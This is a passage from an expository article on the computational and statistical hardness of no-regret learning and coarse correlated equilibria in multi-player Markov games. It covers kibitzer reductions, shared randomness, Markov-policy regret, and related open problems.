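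This single policy is a good approximate equilibrium of the long game, but while both players follow the plan, they do not play a Nash equilibrium of matching pennies in any round. The folk theorem describes the same effect. Repeating a game creates many new equilibria, and some of them may be easier to find. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues showed in 2008 that, with three or more players, repetition does not make Nash equilibria easier to compute in the worst case. Foster and colleagues adapt their construction, which adds a third player, the "kibitzer" (a Yiddish word for an onlooker who offers advice).

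In each round, the two original players choose their actions, and the kibitzer picks one of them and recommends an action. The kibitzer earns whatever that player would have gained by following the advice, and the player loses the same amount. The other player gets nothing. Suppose player 1 shows heads and player 2 shows tails, so that player 1 loses the original game. If the kibitzer advised player 1 to show tails, following the advice would have changed player 1's payoff from −1 to +1, so the kibitzer earns 2 and player 1 loses 2, before dividing by H. If both players toss fair coins, the kibitzer earns zero on average, whatever the advice.

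A kibitzer that knows the players' current mixed strategies can get an average reward of at least zero by recommending a best response, and it can get more unless those strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The other players can therefore hold its reward to zero, as punishment for deviating, only by playing a Nash equilibrium, which is what the reduction is meant to find.

The original players can also avoid losing on average. If a player best responds to the other's strategy, no advice could improve its payoff, and this still holds approximately if it best responds to Vovk's predictions instead. The three rewards add up to zero, apart from tiny extra digits that record everyone's actions. In an approximate CCE, the kibitzer therefore earns about zero or less, and it cannot gain much by deviating. It could deviate by giving the best advice against Vovk's predictions in every round, so that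 advice must be worth very little in some rounds. In those rounds, the predicted strategies are an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game.

Trying every policy at every step no longer works, because a policy may prescribe different strategies after exponentially many different histories. Instead, the algorithm simulates an episode by drawing one of the T policies for the original players and running Vovk's algorithm for the kibitzer, stopping when the best advice would gain almost nothing. This succeeds with probability at least 1/3, and repeating it makes failure as unlikely as desired. Vovk's algorithm is part of the search here, whereas the two-player proof used it only to show that a Nash equilibrium was on the list.

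Theorem 4.3 covers three-player games. If 1 < T < exp(ε²g/16), and small circuits can compute the policies, then a solution to SparseCCE yields a 50ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with about g/2 actions. Because the search is randomised, the theorem relies on a slightly stronger assumption than PPAD ≠ P, though also a widely believed one. It rules out polynomial-time algorithms if PPAD is not contained in RP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a limited chance of reporting failure. The case of two players with history-dependent policies remains open.

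The kibitzer's game has only one state, so the hardness does not depend on complicated transitions. This is compatible with an observation by Farina and colleagues that no-regret learning is efficient in discounted games where a single player controls all transitions, because they measure regret against stationary Markov policies. Such policies prescribe the same behaviour whenever the players return to a state, while the kibitzer's deviation depends on remembering how the others have played.

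### Unknown games with many players

The results so far need complexity assumptions because the algorithm knows the game and, with unlimited computing power, could work out a Nash equilibrium. For unknown games, Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound without any such assumption. The bound holds even when the algorithm can ask about any combination of step, state and joint action, and receives every player's reward and the exact probabilities of the next state. Real players would learn much less from an episode, so the bound applies to them too.

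According to Theorem 5.2, there are n-player games in which solving SparseCCE with accuracy of order 1/n takes at least 2^(an) queries, for some constant a > 0, unless T is itself exponential in n. In these games, the numbers of states, steps and actions per player are at most polynomial in n.

The proof uses the kibitzer again. Rubinstein's 2016 paper also showed that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of an n-player game takes exponentially many payoff queries, even with two actions per player. Two payoff queries to the original game are enough to answer one query about the corresponding kibitzer game. A method that needed few queries for SparseCCE would therefore contradict Rubinstein's bound.

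One episode provides at most as much information as H queries, so learners need exponentially many episodes to bring their regret well below T/n. In normal-form games, by contrast, standard algorithms keep each player's regret at order √(Td), up to logarithmic factors, for any number of players n, even with bandit feedback. With two actions and 20,000 rounds, √(Td) is 200, or 0.01 per round, whether there are 3 players or 300. The learners don't need the full payoff table, which has about 32 billion entries for 30 players with two actions each.

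If the number of players is fixed, the statistical barrier disappears because the game has only polynomially many rewards and transition probabilities. An algorithm can estimate them all and compute a no-regret run from the estimates. With three players, the obstacle is the time this computation takes.

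## Which ways around the hardness remain

The 2023 hardness theorems apply only to efficient algorithms that work in every Markov game, have the players randomise independently, and keep regret small even against history-dependent policies. Dropping any one of these requirements leaves room for positive results. Several exist, although the best-known one for weaker deviations has an error in its proof.

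### Shared randomness

V-learning, which three groups developed independently around 2021, computes a CCE of a Markov game in polynomial time. As Foster and colleagues describe it, the players first learn for K episodes without coordinating, using product Markov policies. K is polynomial in the numbers of states, steps and actions, and grows like 1/ε². The players then combine the policies they used into an ε-CCE, and they need shared random bits to play it.

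To play the CCE, the players first draw one of the K learning episodes at random. At each step, they draw a new episode from those that came before the last one drawn and visited the current state at the same step. Each player then uses the action probabilities it had in the new episode. The players need shared bits so that they all draw the same episodes. In ten-round matching pennies, a player could exploit a mixture of four policies by inferring the opponent's other nine coins from the first. Drawing again at every step makes this kind of inference much less useful.

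The resulting CCE is far from sparse. Foster and colleagues write it as a mixture of up to K^(KHS+1) product policies. With S = 10 states, H = 10 steps and K = 10,000 learning episodes, that limit is a one followed by about four million zeros.

With shared bits, the players can also have low regret. They run V-learning for the first T^(2/3) episodes and play its CCE for the rest. Each learning episode adds at most a constant to the regret, so the learning phase adds order T^(2/3) in total. The CCE has an error of order 1/√(T^(2/3)) = T^(−1/3) per episode, which also adds up to order T^(2/3) over the remaining episodes. For a million episodes, and ignoring factors that depend on the game, the players would learn for 10,000 episodes and have a total regret of about 20,000, or 0.02 per episode.

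The same trick turns any efficient way of computing a CCE into a no-regret algorithm. For example, SPoCMAR, another method that relies on shared bits, gives regret of order T^(3/4). Foster and colleagues therefore consider shared randomness too strong an assumption for a separate theory of no-regret learning. The players also have to follow the draws without looking for an advantage in them, because a CCE deters only deviations chosen before the draw. A player who watches the shared bits might find a profitable deviation during the episode.

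Without shared bits, the players would have to rely on the policies from V-learning's first phase. Earlier work left open whether those policies have sublinear regret. If they did, the second phase would be unnecessary. The 2023 two-player theorem shows that, if PPAD ≠ P, they cannot have sublinear regret in general, because the first phase is efficient and uses only product Markov policies.

Fast equilibrium computation does not remove the hardness. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2026) improved the rate of convergence to a coarse correlated equilibrium from log⁵ T / T to log T / T. If PPAD ≠ P, no efficient method can achieve such a rate against history-dependent deviations just by averaging policies that the players chose independently. According to Yorulmaz and colleagues, it is an open question whether some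 form of coordination weaker than shared random bits would be enough.

### Regret against Markov policies

A player could also settle for no regret against Markov policies. Foster and colleagues use a game to show how much this can miss. The game has one state, two steps and two actions per player, left and right. At step 1, player 1 earns 1/2 if player 2 picks left. At step 2, player 1 earns 1/2 if both players pick the same action. Player 2 picks an action at random at step 1 and repeats it at step 2.

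Every Markov policy for player 1 earns 1/4 on average at each step, for a total of 1/2. It cannot do better at step 2 because it does not depend on what happened at step 1. But player 1 can infer player 2's choice from the reward at step 1. A history-dependent policy can use this to match player 2 every time at step 2, which raises the total to 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4.

The same gap appears when player 2 uses only Markov policies. Suppose player 2 always picks left in odd-numbered episodes and right in even-numbered ones. If player 1 has earned 1/2 per episode after 1,000 episodes, it has no regret against any fixed Markov policy but a regret of 250 against the history-dependent policy.

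Foster and colleagues do not think either notion of regret is definitively the right one, but they point out that many practical applications of multi-agent reinforcement learning use policies with memory. If players can remember earlier events in an episode, a guarantee that ignores memory is weak evidence that they would not want to deviate.

The hardness proofs do not apply to the weaker notion, because the profitable deviation in them uses Vovk's algorithm, which must remember the opponent's earlier actions. In 2022, *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* seemed to provide an efficient algorithm for this case. Erez and colleagues observed that a player's environment changes only because the other players change their policies. If all players use an optimistic algorithm that changes its policy slowly, each can learn at every state with only moderate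 disturbance from the others. They stated a regret bound of order T^(3/4) when players observe the exact expected loss of every action in every state, and T^(8/9) when players see only their own experience and every state is easy enough to reach.

A later revision of the paper reports an error in the argument. Yorulmaz and colleagues now say its sublinear guarantee covers games in which players affect each other's costs but not each other's transitions. This restriction excludes most of what makes Markov games difficult. They list efficient independent learning with Markov policies in general games as an open problem.

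Foster and colleagues also discuss DORIS, an algorithm with regret of order √T against any chosen class of policies. With a fixed number of players, it needs only polynomially many episodes to compete with all deterministic Markov policies. But it stores a weight for every policy, as Hedge would, and the players must reveal their policies after each episode.

### Exponentially many episodes

Independent learners can have vanishing regret against history-dependent policies if they have enough time. Yorulmaz and colleagues gave an algorithm in September 2026 whose average play is a CCE with error of order

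T^(−3/(3H+1)).

Each episode takes polynomial time, but the number of episodes grows exponentially with the number of steps H. Ignoring constants, reaching an error ε of 0.1 takes about 215 episodes for H = 2, 215,000 for H = 5 and 2 × 10¹⁰ for H = 10. For any fixed H, that number is polynomial in 1/ε and does not depend on the number of states. The algorithm does not contradict the 2023 theorems, because the hard games in those theorems get longer as they get larger.

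The growth with H comes from the learning rates. Regret at a late step depends on how often the game reaches each situation there, which depends on what the players do at earlier steps. If the earlier policies change quickly, a player at the late step keeps learning for a mix of situations that no longer applies. The resulting error is roughly the previous step's learning rate divided by the current step's. To keep it at 0.1, each step has to learn ten times as fast as the step before. With ten steps and 2 × 10¹⁰ episodes, the learning rate rises from about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ at the first step to about 0.5 at the last, up to a constant factor, and most of the episodes are needed for the first step to learn at all.

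The constants make the guarantee much worse. For two players with two actions each, ten steps and costs of up to 1 per step, the published bound requires more than 10⁵⁶ episodes to reach an error of 0.1. Actual play may converge much faster. In the paper's experiments on four small games, the error fell over 1,000 episodes when players observed exact expected costs, and over 500,000 episodes when they saw only their own experience. The second version of the algorithm repeats each policy for a block of episodes to estimate the costs, and its guarantee requires every state to remain reachable with at least some minimum probability.

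In discounted games, the players can ignore everything after a certain number of steps, which grows only like log(1/ε) for an error ε and a fixed discount factor γ. Yorulmaz and colleagues therefore get a quasi-polynomial bound on the number of episodes, roughly 1/ε raised to a power of order log(1/ε). For γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the players need to consider 6 steps, and the bound is about 170 million episodes, ignoring constants. For γ = 0.9 and the same error, they need to consider 51 steps, and the bound is about 10⁶⁷ episodes.

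Assuming the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, their lower bound for discounted games rules out polynomial-time algorithms when the required error shrinks as some power of the game's size. They conclude that quasi-polynomial time is about the best one can hope for. The lower bound does not rule out algorithms that are slower than polynomial but faster than theirs, and they list this gap as an open problem.

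### Games with special structure

The hardness results are worst-case, so they do not rule out efficient learning in particular classes of games. Two-player zero-sum games are the clearest example, since their Nash equilibria are easy to compute. Erez and colleagues cite an algorithm by Wei and colleagues whose policies approach a Nash equilibrium at rate 1/√T when players observe exact expected costs, which gives regret of order √T. The same bound holds for regret against history-dependent policies, because the opponent uses a Markov policy in each episode and remembering earlier steps gives no advantage against a single known Markov policy.

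No-regret learning against stationary Markov policies is also efficient in the discounted games that Farina and colleagues study, where one player controls all transitions but every player can affect the rewards. How often each state is visited depends only on the controller's policy. Any other player's payoff is therefore a sum over states with weights that its own actions cannot change, so that player can learn separately at each state. The controller can choose the visiting frequencies directly. Its payoff is linear in them, and a small set of linear constraints describes which frequencies are possible.

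Yet Farina and colleagues also prove that computing a stationary Markov CCE in these games is PPAD-complete, even with two players who have two actions each. The two results concern different objects. No-regret learning produces a list of policies, and the players use a shared seed to draw one, which they follow throughout. A stationary Markov CCE is a single rule that assigns each state one distribution over joint actions, and the players draw a new joint action from it at every visit.

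A small game illustrates the difference. Player 1 controls the transitions and moves from a start state to either B or C, after which the game ends. Ignoring discounting, B always pays player 1 0.5, while C pays 1 if player 2 cooperates there and 0 if not. Player 2 earns the same in every case. A shared coin toss selects one of two plans:

- Player 1 goes to B, and player 2 would refuse to cooperate at C.
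- Player 1 goes to C, and player 2 cooperates there.

Player 1 earns 0.75 on average under the mixture of the two plans. Always going to B would earn it 0.5, and so would always going to C, because player 2 would refuse half the time. The mixture is therefore a CCE. If the players replace the mixture with a single rule that reproduces what actually happens in each state, player 1 still goes to B or C with equal probability. But player 2 now always cooperates at C, because it never actually refuses there under the mixture. Player 1 can then earn 1 by always going to C, so the new rule is not a CCE.

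In this game, the obvious repair is for player 1 to go to C every time. In general, though, changing the rule at one state alters the incentives at others. Farina and colleagues use these links between states to encode a PPAD-complete problem about circuits. Finding a solution in which no player can gain by deviating from any starting state is hard even when the allowed error is fixed. If the condition applies only to the given starting distribution, they prove hardness when the allowed error shrinks polynomially with the size of the game, and need a further assumption to prove it for a fixed error.

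Earlier hardness proofs for stationary CCE used games in which the players took turns controlling the state, so every CCE amounted to a Nash equilibrium. Farina and colleagues' proof works even though their CCE need not contain a Nash equilibrium. In their proof, the hardness comes from requiring a single rule that applies at every visit to a state. Backward induction avoids this requirement by letting the rule change from step to step.

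### Sparse equilibria in other games

Other researchers have used the link between sparse CCEs and Nash equilibria to prove limits on learning outside Markov games. Anagnostides, Kalavasis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria and Lower Bounds*, applied it to extensive-form games, which describe play as a tree of moves. They showed that, barring a major breakthrough in complexity theory, any polynomial-time learning algorithm needs at least

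2^(log^(1/2−o(1)) N)

rounds to bring average regret below a certain constant, where N is the number of nodes in the tree and o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as N grows.

This function grows faster than any power of log N but more slowly than any power of N. Ignoring the o(1) term, a tree with 2¹⁰⁰ nodes would need about 1,000 rounds and one with 2⁴⁰⁰ nodes about a million. In normal-form games with 2¹⁰⁰ and 2⁴⁰⁰ actions, Hedge would need a number of rounds proportional to 100 and 400, respectively. The result separates games on trees from normal-form games, but it is much weaker than the 2023 theorems for Markov games, which rule out every polynomial number of episodes.

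Anagnostides and colleagues also derived a lower bound for Hedge and Optimistic Hedge in normal-form games with d actions. To reach a CCE of constant accuracy, both need at least 2^((log log d)^(1/2−o(1))) rounds, whatever their learning rate. They describe this as the first nontrivial lower bound for these algorithms that depends on the number of actions. But the bound is extremely small. With 2^65,536 actions, the formula gives about 16 rounds if one ignores the o(1) term, while Hedge's upper bound is proportional to log d, which is about 45,000. The result therefore gives no reason to expect Hedge to be slow in an ordinary normal-form game.

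### Two players with memory

The 2023 theorems leave open whether SparseCCE is hard for two players whose policies may depend on history.

A hardness proof cannot simply repeat a hard two-player game many times, as in their first proof, and extract a Nash equilibrium of the original game from any sparse CCE of the repeated one. In 2005, Littman and Stone published an algorithm that finds an exact Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated two-player game in polynomial time, and Foster and colleagues say it extends to a finite number of rounds. Such an equilibrium is already a sparse CCE, so if one could always efficiently extract a Nash equilibrium of the original game from it, every PPAD problem would have a polynomial-time algorithm.

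The repeated game is easier because the players can punish deviations. With two players, finding the harshest punishment is a zero-sum problem that linear programming can solve. The three-player proof needs the kibitzer to rule out this approach.

Littman and Stone's algorithm does not settle the question in the other direction either, because a general two-player Markov game need not repeat the same situation, so the players may have no later chance to punish a deviation. The 2026 hardness results do not cover this case, because Yorulmaz and colleagues require both players' policies to be Markov, while Farina and colleagues study stationary Markov CCEs, which need not be sparse.
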